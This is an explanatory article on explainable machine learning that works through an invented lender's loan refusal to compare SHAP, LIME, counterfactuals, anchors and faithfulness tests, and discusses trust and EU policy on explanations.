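# Trustworthy explanations of machine-learning predictions, and the laws that demand them

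## Prediction models, explainers and a worked loan refusal

Explainable machine learning is the study of methods for saying why a computer model made a particular prediction. A prediction model is a program, fitted to past data, that turns recorded facts about a case, called features, into a score or a class. A bank's model, for example, may use an applicant's income and payment history to estimate the chance of repayment. To fit a model, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs match what happened in thousands of earlier cases as closely as possible. The resulting rules aren't written by hand, so no one initially knows what they are.

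An explainer is a method for describing why a prediction model gave a certain output. If the method is separate from the model and runs after the prediction, the result is called a post-hoc explanation. Lenders, employers and public bodies use prediction models in decisions about people, and laws in the European Union and elsewhere now require them to explain some of those decisions.

### Opacity, and the people who ask

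A model can be hard to understand for largely unrelated reasons. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) identifies three in systems such as credit scoring. A company or a state may keep the workings secret, and most people lack the technical training to read them. The third reason is the machine-learning methods themselves and the scale at which they run. This technical opacity is the main reason explainers exist, and it would remain even if a lender published everything to an audience of programmers.

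In a linear regression, each feature has one fixed weight, so anyone can see what it does. A deep neural network sends the features through many layers of calculation in which thousands or billions of numbers interact. Such networks can have more adjustable numbers than there are data points to fit them to, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for bank supervisors. Financial firms often use gradient boosting instead, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. A person can easily read one small tree, but not the sum of four hundred. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported uses, far ahead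 of any other type of model. In the same survey, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because they had bought it from someone else.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give three uses of an explanation for the person affected by a decision: to understand why it was made, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result next time. Staff who make decisions with a model's help need some way to check that its recommendation is plausible before they act on it. Company directors, for example, remain legally responsible for a decision even when they follow a model's recommendation, according to *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024).

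Developers mostly want explanations so that they can find faults in a model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a model that sorted internet posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. An explanation of a single post showed that the prediction rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Developers could not have found this fault from the accuracy figure alone. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) found that most deployments of explainers served engineers debugging a model rather than the people the model affected.

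Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities, so that supervisors can judge whether the outputs are appropriate and hold the firms to account.

Some of these people need a local explanation, which covers one decision, and others need a global explanation, which covers how the model behaves across all cases. In a loan example from Fresz and colleagues, a local explanation is that the bank rejected an application because of a low income, and a global one is that every applicant with an income above €100,000 gets a loan. Customers mostly want local explanations, while developers and regulators care more about global ones. But a customer who suspects discrimination needs more than an explanation of one refusal, because discrimination shows up in the pattern of decisions across applicants.

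*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, proposes that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what were the main factors in the decision, would changing a certain factor have changed the decision, and why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one? Explainers differ considerably in which of these questions they can answer, as a small example shows.

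### The refused applicant

Loan refusals are the field's standard example. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal experts require from explanations, used a scenario in which a bank refuses an ordinary customer credit because of a predicted risk score and sends them an explanation. The scenario assumed that the bank explains truthfully and does not try to manipulate anyone. The example below makes the same assumption about an invented lender, whose model is small enough to check by hand.

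The model uses three features, each of which is 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not: L for low income, M for a missed payment, U for high use of credit cards. The score is the predicted chance of repayment:

score = 0.90 − 0.06M − 0.14U − 0.20LM

The lender approves applicants who score 0.65 or more. The last term is a product, so it is nonzero only when L and M are both 1. Low income therefore lowers the score by 0.20 if the applicant has also missed a payment, and otherwise has no effect. Statisticians call such a joint effect an interaction, and models like gradient-boosted trees contain many of them.

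| Low income (L) | Missed payment (M) | High card use (U) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | approved |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | approved |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 | approved |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | approved |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | approved |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | approved |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | refused |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | refused |

The applicant has all three faults and is in the bottom row of the table. The model's prediction is 0.90 − 0.06 − 0.14 − 0.20 = 0.50, and the lender refuses the loan.

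The table covers all eight profiles, so it is a complete global account of the model, and anyone can check an explainer's output against it. But a model with thirty yes-or-no features would need a table with more than a billion rows, and real features such as income take many more than two values.

### Dividing the gap: Shapley values and SHAP

An attribution is a number for how much a feature raised or lowered the prediction relative to a reference profile, which is the case or group of cases the person is compared with. The natural choice here is the profile with no faults, which scores 0.90. The applicant scores 0.40 less, and the attributions must divide that 0.40 among three features.

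Card use is easy to account for because it lowers the score by 0.14 whatever the other features are. The 0.20 that low income and the missed payment cause jointly is harder to divide. Suppose we start from the faultless profile and add the applicant's faults one at a time. If low income is added before the missed payment, it has no effect, and the missed payment then lowers the score by 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26. If the missed payment is added before low income, it lowers the score by 0.06, and low income then lowers it by 0.20. There is no reason to prefer either order.

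In 1953, the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. It averages what each player adds over every possible order in which the players could join.

| Order in which the faults appear | L | M | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, M, U | 0 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| L, U, M | 0 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| U, L, M | 0 | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| M, L, U | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
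| M, U, L | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| U, M, L | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.10** | **−0.16** | **−0.14** |

The three averages add up to −0.40, exactly the gap. For a model with any number n of features, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where S runs over all sets of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score of someone who has the applicant's values for the features in S and the reference values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

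Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a general tool called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Others had already applied Shapley values to prediction models, but Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions together. The numbers must sum to the model's output (local accuracy). A feature that is absent from the case must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall.

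The proof holds only once we define what it means for a feature to be "absent". In the loan example, an absent feature takes the value it has in the faultless profile, so the −0.10 for low income is meaningful only as a comparison with an applicant who has no faults. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, has no single reference profile and instead uses the model's average output over all cases that share the features switched on so far. Because that average is hard to compute, they suggest approximating it by treating the features as independent of each other. Among real borrowers, low income and missed payments presumably go together, in which case the exact average and the approximation give different attributions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe these and other options and conclude that every attribution method makes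 such assumptions.

SHAP values are also hard to compute exactly, because the number of sets S doubles with each added feature. SHAP software therefore works from samples or uses shortcuts that particular types of model allow. SHAP is still popular. In the Bank of England survey, 81% of firms using AI used some explainability method, and SHAP, at 64%, was second only to general rankings of which features matter most.

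### Fitting a simpler model: surrogates and LIME

One can also get attributions by fitting a simple model, a surrogate, to the outputs of the complicated one. Take the eight scores in the table of profiles, forget the formula behind them, and look for the sum of separate L, M and U terms that comes closest to all eight, in the usual sense of the smallest total squared error. Since every combination occurs exactly once, the arithmetic is short. The four low-income profiles average 0.70 and the other four 0.80, so the coefficient of L is −0.10. The same comparison gives 0.67 against 0.83 for a missed payment and 0.68 against 0.82 for high card use. The result is

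surrogate score = 0.95 − 0.10L − 0.16M − 0.14U

These numbers match the Shapley values partly by luck, because the model's only interaction involves two features and both methods happen to split it equally. If the 0.20 penalty had required all three faults at once, Shapley values would have given each feature a third of it, and this surrogate would have given each a quarter. Even here the constants differ, since the surrogate starts at 0.95 and gives the applicant 0.55 instead of 0.50. It misses all eight true scores by 0.05, because no sum of separate terms can reproduce a penalty that applies only to a combination.

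This surrogate is global, because every profile counts equally in the fit. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the paper with the newsgroup example, makes the fit local. It generates variations on the case being explained by switching off some of its features at random, runs the prediction model on each variation, and gives more weight to the results for variations closer to the original. Then it fits a linear model to the weighted results, usually with a limit on the number of features so that a person can understand it. The method is "model-agnostic" because it only needs to be able to run the prediction model, so it works on a neural network as well as on trees.

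LIME's weights fall off exponentially with the square of the distance. For yes-or-no features and ordinary straight-line distance, that comes to multiplying the weight by a fixed factor for each feature that differs. Let the factor be one half. A profile that differs from the applicant's in one feature then counts half as much as the applicant's own, and the faultless profile, which differs in all three, counts an eighth. Fitted to all eight profiles with these weights, the surrogate becomes

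local surrogate score = 0.989 − 0.133L − 0.193M − 0.140U

and puts the applicant at about 0.52, nearer the truth. Low income now looks worse than it did, since the profiles close to the applicant's mostly include a missed payment, and that is where low income does its damage. Shrink the neighbourhood further and the coefficients approach −0.20, −0.26 and −0.14, the effects of changing one feature at a time from where the applicant stands.

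Whoever runs LIME chooses how large the neighbourhood is. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb, and they derived the weights that make the same kind of regression return Shapley values. With three features, those weights force the regression to fit the applicant and the faultless profile exactly, and they count the six profiles in between equally. The constant then drops from 0.95 to 0.90, and the three coefficients do not change.

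### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual is a statement of which change in the features would have changed the decision. It does not divide up anything. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant whom a lender turns down on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. To find such a statement one changes something about the case, holds the rest constant, and runs the model again. The applicant in the loan example has three single changes to try:

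- Without the missed payment the score is 0.76, and the lender approves.
- With a higher income it is 0.70, and the lender approves.
- With lower card use it is 0.64, and the lender still refuses, by a hundredth.

So there are two counterfactuals, each requiring a single change. Wachter and colleagues consider the smallest change that gives the desired result ideal, but they add that a varied set of counterfactuals is often more helpful, and that the choice should take into account whether the person can alter the feature at all. Here, the applicant can't undo the missed payment, and their income may rise but they can rarely raise it at will. Card use is probably the easiest of the three to reduce, but reducing it alone would not change the decision.

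High card use has a Shapley value of −0.14 and low income only −0.10, yet a higher income would win the loan and lower card use would not. Both results are correct. The Shapley value of low income is an average that includes the orders in which low income comes before the missed payment and has no effect. The counterfactual starts from this applicant, who has already missed a payment, so low income lowers the prediction by the full 0.20. A customer who treated the attributions as a list of things to fix, largest first, would pay down the credit card before trying to raise their income and would be refused again.

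Counterfactuals appeal to lenders because they disclose very little of the formula. They also suit people with no technical training; Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think that telling someone their mortgage would have been approved with 15% less debt may serve the average consumer better than a technical account. But a counterfactual describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues compare it with the beliefs of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. A different star sign would have changed that belief, even though star signs have no bearing on who is trustworthy. Similarly, the 0.70 is the score this lender would have given a richer applicant, and it doesn't establish whether that applicant would have been more likely to repay.

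### Rules, and models that need no explainer

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed explaining predictions with if-then rules. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the case being explained, that almost guarantees the model's prediction whatever the case's other features are. A rule's precision is the share of randomly varied cases satisfying it that receive the same prediction, and the paper requires this to be at least 95%. Its coverage is the proportion of all cases to which it applies. The search starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that raises precision most, until the rule reaches the required precision. The method was applied to a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad, and it extracted the rule that the model predicts a bad loan if the FICO score (an American credit rating)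 is 649 or less.

The refused applicant's anchor is "low income and a missed payment". Two of the eight profiles satisfy it and the lender refuses both, so its precision is 100%, and its coverage is 25% if all profiles are equally common. Neither condition is enough alone, because half the profiles with low income get the loan, as do half of those with a missed payment. The rule leaves out card use, which changes the score in every row of the table but never the decision.

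Ribeiro and colleagues designed anchors to fix a weakness in LIME, their earlier method. A LIME explanation doesn't indicate which other cases it applies to, so readers may apply it too broadly. An anchor includes the conditions under which it applies. Readers know what the model will do in cases that meet those conditions, but learn nothing about other cases.

The alternative is an interpretable model, which needs no explainer because it is simple enough for its own formula or rules to serve as the explanation. As Lundberg and Lee write, "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Examples include small decision trees and additive models, which add up a separate term for each feature. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules, so a tree with hundreds of branches is not interpretable in practice. Some researchers hold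 that high-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models. The invented lender's formula is already interpretable. If only the decision is needed, a tree with two questions would be enough: has the applicant missed a payment, and if so, is the income low?

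## What makes an explanation trustworthy

Real applicants get an explanation in a letter and have to decide whether to believe it without a complete table of the lender's model to check it against.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude toward a person or thing, and trustworthiness is a property of that person or thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes two main senses in which trust can be warranted. Trust is justified if it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if the trusted party is trustworthy. An investor who checks the accounts carefully but is still deceived by a skilled fraud has justified trust that is not well-grounded.

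*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) adapts these ideas to AI. On its account, people trust a model when they believe it will keep to a "contract" and accept the risk that it won't. A contract is an expectation about the model's behaviour, such as accurate predictions or equal treatment of different races. With a credit score, the loan officer risks a default and the applicant risks being denied a loan they deserve. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, and people's trust is warranted only if it results from that ability.

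We can test whether trust meets the causal condition by making the model worse and seeing whether people trust it less. If they trust it because of its polished interface, they will trust the worse model just as much, so their trust was unwarranted even if the original model was excellent. The same test would work on explanations. A lender could replace the attributions in its letters with random numbers, and if customers found the letters just as convincing, their trust did not depend on the attributions.

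More trust is therefore not always better. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful when it leads someone to distrust a model that can't fulfil its contract. The philosopher Onora O'Neill similarly argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that financial audits are worth having only if they help people trust the trustworthy and withhold trust from the rest.

Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish two sources of warranted trust. A doctor can earn extrinsic trust through a long record of correct diagnoses, or intrinsic trust by giving good reasons for a particular diagnosis. For a model, extrinsic trust comes from test results. An explanation can provide intrinsic trust, but only if the reader understands how the model actually reached its output and finds that process sensible.

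### Five conditions, and how each can fail

A refused loan applicant has to trust several things at once, some of which depend on the lender rather than the model. The data about the applicant must be correct, and the model must predict reliably. The explanation method must describe the model faithfully and give stable results. The lender must report the explanation honestly, and the applicant must be able to use it. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

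The applicant with a low income, a missed payment and high card use scores 0.50, and the lender requires 0.65. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, the correct record would give a score of 0.76 and the lender would approve. The refusal is then a mistake, even though nothing is wrong with the model, the explainer or the letter. The explanation helps because it names the missed payment, which the applicant can recognise as false. Langenbucher's *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust* includes checking the data among the reasons a consumer might want a credit score explained.

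Even if the record is correct, the model may be wrong about people like the applicant. Perhaps 80% of people with this profile repay, but the model predicts 50% because the lender fitted it to loans from a recession. The attributions would be the same as before, because they divide up the model's output and contain no information about who repays.

The explainer can fail even with a perfect model. A lender could base its letters on the global surrogate fitted earlier, 0.95 − 0.10L − 0.16M − 0.14U, which agrees with the model on seven of the eight decisions. The exception is applicants with a low income and a missed payment but no high card use. The surrogate passes them with 0.69, while the model refuses them with 0.64. An applicant with all three problems would therefore be advised to pay down the credit card, and would then be refused again. Explanations can also be unstable. The local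 surrogate put low income at −0.133 and card use at −0.140. Because LIME works from random samples, the order of two numbers this close could easily change between runs, and an applicant who asked twice might get two different rankings.

So far we have assumed that the lender is honest. But a lender that also sells debt-consolidation loans might mention only the card use. Its −0.14 is correct and nothing in the letter is false, but the applicant never hears about the missed payment or the low income, either of which decided the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally require a trustworthy party to be willing as well as competent. A model has no will of its own, so Jacovi and colleagues treat trust in its developer as trust between people and leave it outside their definitions.

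Finally, the lender might send all three Shapley values, correct to two decimal places, without mentioning that they compare the applicant with someone who has no faults. O'Neill complains that many systems of accountability produce information that non-experts can't use, such as the paperwork doctors hand to patients. Simplicity alone doesn't solve this. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a layperson may follow every step of a small decision tree for a specialist task and still not know whether the steps are good.

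Even when all five conditions hold, the decision may be unfair or illegal. As Langenbucher notes, someone can understand how a decision came about and still object to it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

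An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Some explainers are text generators trained on human-written explanations. They learn what people find reasonable to write about a case, which may have nothing to do with the model's actual calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. The advice to pay down the credit card is a milder case, since almost anyone would think it sensible even though it is false of this model.

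An explanation that is faithful but implausible can be very useful. One such explanation exposed the religious-post classifier's reliance on "Posting" and "Host". An explainer built to convince its readers would have picked words like "God" and "church", and the developers might have kept the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), by the same two researchers, argues that pursuing plausibility for its own sake is an ethical issue, because it serves the explainer's interest in persuading people whether or not the model is correct.

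Readers can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if readers knew how the model worked, they wouldn't need an explanation. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures only plausibility, and testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model itself. Those experiments rely on indirect measures that can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes the problem as open.

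Jacovi and Goldberg also think we should ask how faithful an explainer is for a given model and kind of case, rather than whether it is faithful at all. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so a critic can always find a case where the two differ. Their approach seems right, but a high average doesn't help the person whose case is an exception. The surrogate above is right about seven decisions out of eight, but this applicant would be making plans based on the one it gets wrong.

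### Right and wrong predictions

Whether an explanation is faithful and whether the prediction is right are separate matters, so there are four combinations.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation faithful** | The stated reasons produced the output. They may still be poor reasons that happened to work in this case. | The stated reasons produced the error, so the reader can look for the fault among them. |
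| **Explanation unfaithful** | The prediction stands, but the reader has learned nothing about how the model made it and can't safely apply the explanation to other cases. | The reader may accept a bad decision because the reasons sound good, or contest a reason that played no part in it. |

The religious-post classifier's predictions mostly belong in the top left, since it was right 94% of the time for reasons that would fail on posts from other sources. The applicant with the namesake's missed payment is in the top right and has the best chance of getting the decision reversed.

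Readers rarely know both whether an explanation is faithful to the model and whether the prediction is right. They can't observe faithfulness, and when a lender refuses a loan, no one finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. An odd explanation might mean that the model relies on odd factors or that the explainer has misdescribed sensible ones. A convincing explanation is evidence that the prediction is right only if someone has tested the explainer separately.

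Usefulness doesn't make an explanation trustworthy either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer for a text classifier that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to rely on predictions that came with sensible-looking explanations, and they would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with the classifier's output.

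### A single score for trust

Because explanations can fail in so many ways, certifying them with a single number is an attractive idea. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) propose a Trust Score for explainers that produce attributions. They tested it on SHAP and LIME explanations of three types of model, which predicted the level of chronic malnutrition from 253 food security records in Madagascar, each with 83 features.

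The score has two ingredients. For robustness, R, the researchers add a little random noise to a case ten times and run the explainer each time. They rescale each set of attributions to sum to 1, measure how far it has moved from the original set, and subtract the average distance from 1. For fidelity, F, they take the k features that the explainer ranks highest, replace them with their averages in the data, and run the model again:

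$$F_k = 1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|}$$

Here f(x) is the model's output for the case and f(x∖k) its output after the replacement. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) F is the average over five values of k, from 3 to 82. The Trust Score is then

$$T=\alpha R+\beta F,\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

with both weights at one half unless the auditor chooses otherwise.

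The fidelity formula has a serious problem. It gives a value near 1 when replacing the top features hardly moves the prediction, but Ralinirina and colleagues describe such a value as a sign that the prediction shifts noticeably. In the loan example, if all eight profiles are equally common, every feature averages one half. Replacing the missed payment then moves the applicant's score from 0.50 to 0.63, so an explainer that ranked it highest would get a fidelity of 0.74 for k = 1. Replacing card use moves the score only to 0.57, so an explainer that ranked card use highest would get 0.86. An explainer that ranked the applicant's shoe size highest would get the maximum of 1, even though the model doesn't use shoe size.

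The published results match the formula rather than the description. For the neural network, replacing SHAP's top three features changed the output by about 16% on average, while replacing LIME's changed it by less than 2%. SHAP's features evidently mattered more, yet LIME has the higher Trust Score, 0.812 against 0.729. If a larger change counted as higher fidelity, as the description implies, SHAP would lead by roughly 0.47 to 0.43.

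Even with a corrected formula, averaging the scores would still be a problem. In some cases where XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, was almost certain of its prediction, SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero. A list of zeros can't be rescaled to sum to 1, so Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to each entry. An explanation that is blank before and after the noise then counts as perfectly stable. XGBoost with SHAP scored 0.978 for robustness and 0.620 for fidelity, which average to 0.799. That is higher than the 0.756 for LIME on a random forest (another model made of many trees), but a reader can't tell from 0.799 that some of the explanations were empty. The researchers openly report the blank explanations and fairly conclude that a model can be almost perfectly accurate on test data while its explanations are worthless.

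An average lets high stability make up for low faithfulness, but a false explanation is no better for being the same every time. Two separate scores, each with its own minimum, would avoid this. Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a matter of judgement, and suggest that stability may deserve more weight when the audience is non-technical. This seems backwards, because non-technical people are the least able to notice when a stable explanation is false.

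The score also covers only the explainer. It doesn't measure whether the data are correct, the model is reliable, the lender is honest or the applicant can use the result, though a customer who saw "Trust Score: 0.87" on a letter could easily assume it did. O'Neill similarly criticizes school league tables that count exam passes. They are easy to read only because they treat passes in all subjects as equivalent, which goes well beyond the evidence.

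### "Trustworthy" in European policy

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, aims, among other things, to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The phrase is still in Article 1 of the July 2026 consolidated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. Langenbucher points out that the Act doesn't define "trustworthy." The word appears mostly in its everyday sense, in passages that explain the reasons for the rules, and the duties to explain decisions are in separate articles.

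One of those passages, Recital 27, refers back to guidelines by an independent expert group that the European Commission had appointed. The group presented them in April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group meant AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social setting. It set seven requirements:

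- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety, which includes accuracy
- privacy and data governance, which includes the quality of data
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability, which includes redress

In July 2020 the group added a checklist with which organisations can assess themselves. Recital 27 describes the principles as non-binding.

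"Trustworthy" in this sense applies to a whole system and the organisation around it, and explanations are one part of one requirement. In the comments on the draft, AlgorithmWatch's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* questioned what the word adds to "reliable" or "ethical", and whether the AI or the people behind it should be trustworthy. The loan example suggests that both must be, since no property of the model can make the lender's letter honest.

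The Commission's brief summary of the guidelines states that explanations should suit the person who receives them. It does not require them to match the model. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, report that the expert group preferred the term "explicability", meaning that people can understand and challenge a system's capabilities, its purpose, and how it reaches its decisions. Their review of policy documents from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom found that the requirements for explanations were often coarse, partly because there is no consensus on what counts as a valid explanation.

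## Whether an explanation matches the model

Researchers can measure faithfulness in several ways by running the model. Even for a model as small as the invented lender's, different measures can give the best score to different explanations of the same refusal.

### Comparing outputs

If the explanation is itself a small model, we can run both models on the same cases and compare the results. The global surrogate fitted earlier misses the lender's true score by 0.05 on every profile. Whether 0.05 is a lot depends on how much the scores vary. The usual measure, R², therefore divides the average squared error by the variance of the model's scores:

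$$R^2=1-\frac{0.05^2}{0.0163}\approx 0.85$$

An R² of 1 is a perfect match. An R² of 0 is no better than giving every applicant the average score, 0.75.

Applicants care more about the decision than the score, so we can also count how often the surrogate and the model give the same decision. They agree on seven of the eight profiles. The exception is the profile the refused applicant would have after paying down the credit card. The surrogate gives it 0.69, which is a pass, while the model gives it 0.64, which is a refusal.

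Neither figure shows this. R² does not depend on the approval threshold of 0.65. If the lender approved everyone scoring 0.60 or above, the same surrogate would match the model on all eight decisions, and its R² would be unchanged. Agreement on decisions can be high simply because most decisions go one way. A surrogate that approves everyone agrees with the model on six of the eight profiles.

Even a perfect match may be misleading. Suppose that everyone in the lender's files with a low income has also missed a payment. Then the surrogate 0.90 − 0.20L − 0.06M − 0.14U reproduces every score in the files, so its R² is 1. But if the applicant has a wrongly recorded missed payment removed, this surrogate gives 0.56, a refusal, while the model gives 0.76. The surrogate subtracts 0.20 for low income alone, whereas the model subtracts it only when the applicant has also missed a payment.

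Local surrogates can be wrong even about the case they are meant to explain. LIME's surrogate gave the applicant 0.52 instead of the model's 0.50, and Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found that LIME systematically fails to reproduce the model's output in this way. They distinguish two kinds of error. Fidelity error is the average squared gap between the explanation's output and the model's over randomly varied cases. Relevance error applies to explanations that name a set of features, and is the chance that someone with the same values for those features gets a different decision. If a lender approves someone because of a good income and low debts, a relevance error of 0.02 means that it refuses 2% of the people who share both.

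Relevance error is closer to what a customer wants to know. For the refused applicant, the missed payment and high card use have the two largest Shapley values. Two profiles have both features, and the lender approves one of them, so an explanation that names this pair has a relevance error of 50% if the two profiles are equally common. An explanation that names low income and the missed payment has a relevance error of zero.

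Koriche and colleagues prove that, for linear explanations with k features, relevance error is at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times fidelity error. A larger σ means the varied cases lie closer to the original. If all cases count equally, σ is 0 and the factor is 2^k, or 8 for three features. A small fidelity error is therefore only a weak guarantee of a small relevance error, unless the explanation uses few features or is very local.

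### Removing and keeping features

We can test attributions in a different way, by checking whether the features they rank highest affect the model's output. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when we remove those features, and a large change counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency measures how close the output stays to the original when we keep only those features. In the loan example, "removing" a feature can mean giving it the value it has in the faultless profile.

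| Features named | Score after removing them | Score after keeping only them |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, high card use | 0.90 | 0.70 (approved) |
| Low income, missed payment | 0.76 | 0.64 (refused) |

The applicant's actual score is 0.50. Removing the missed payment and card use moves it further than removing low income and the missed payment, so the first pair ranks higher on comprehensiveness. The second pair ranks higher on sufficiency, because low income and the missed payment alone are enough for a refusal. The results differ because the tests measure different things, so a developer who reports only one test can choose which explanation looks better.

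The scores also apply only to the model tested, so a lender that retrains its model would have to test its explainer again. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) applied both tests to SHAP explanations of a model that sorts judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They then retrained the model with a penalty meant to weaken stereotypes. Its accuracy and measured fairness did not change, but the explanations became less sufficient in all five training runs.

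Removing a feature also creates odd inputs. If a 70-year-old has had the same bank account for 45 years, replacing their age with the average, 40, makes the account older than its owner. The training data included no such person, so the model's output may be arbitrary, and the test would count the result as evidence about the importance of age.

Sarpong and Commey describe a long-running dispute over this problem in Shapley values. An interventional value sets a feature to its reference value and leaves the others unchanged, which can produce the impossible customer. A conditional value, which Lundberg and Lee use in their definition of SHAP, averages over people who share some of the applicant's features, so the cases it considers are realistic. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because interventional ones can give implausibly large attributions to strongly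 correlated features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum object that conditional values confuse association with causation, because a feature the model ignores can get credit when it is correlated with one the model uses.

Both sides have a point, as the lender whose low-income customers had all missed a payment shows. Testing only realistic cases would never reveal that the perfect-looking surrogate is wrong about low income. But the model's own score for a low-income customer with a clean record is a guess, because its training data included no such customers. Odd inputs are therefore a legitimate way to find out what a program computes, but its outputs for them are poor evidence about people.

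ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is one attempt to avoid testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. The tester replaces the highest-ranked features with their averages across the data, trains a new model on the altered data and measures how much accuracy drops. However, this tests the new model instead of the original, and the new model may make up for the loss with other features that carry the same information.

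Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, ran ROAR with five attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME, on census income data and credit card default data. Scores ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 on the income data and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit data (lower is better). Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features. The test may instead be too insensitive to distinguish them, because the same methods differed widely on artificial data.

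### Tests against a known answer

The cleanest test is to explain a model whose workings are already known. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, which used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. One of their models was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and some terms for pairs of features, so its overall ranking of the features can be read directly off the model. They then treated the model as opaque, applied LIME and KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that works on any model), and compared the resulting rankings with the model's own.

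They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two rankings order each pair of features. It is 1 if the rankings order every pair the same way and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs. KernelSHAP reached 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500, or about 86% and then over 93% of pairs ordered correctly. LIME stayed near 0.626, or 81% of pairs, however many samples it got. About six of LIME's ten highest-ranked features were among the true ten, an overlap of 0.45, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

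This is good evidence that post-hoc explainers lose information even under favourable conditions. But the rankings cover the whole population, so errors in individual explanations could be larger. Some of the mismatch may also come from the choice of how to divide the model's joint terms among single features, which any ranking of single features requires, as with the lender's 0.20.

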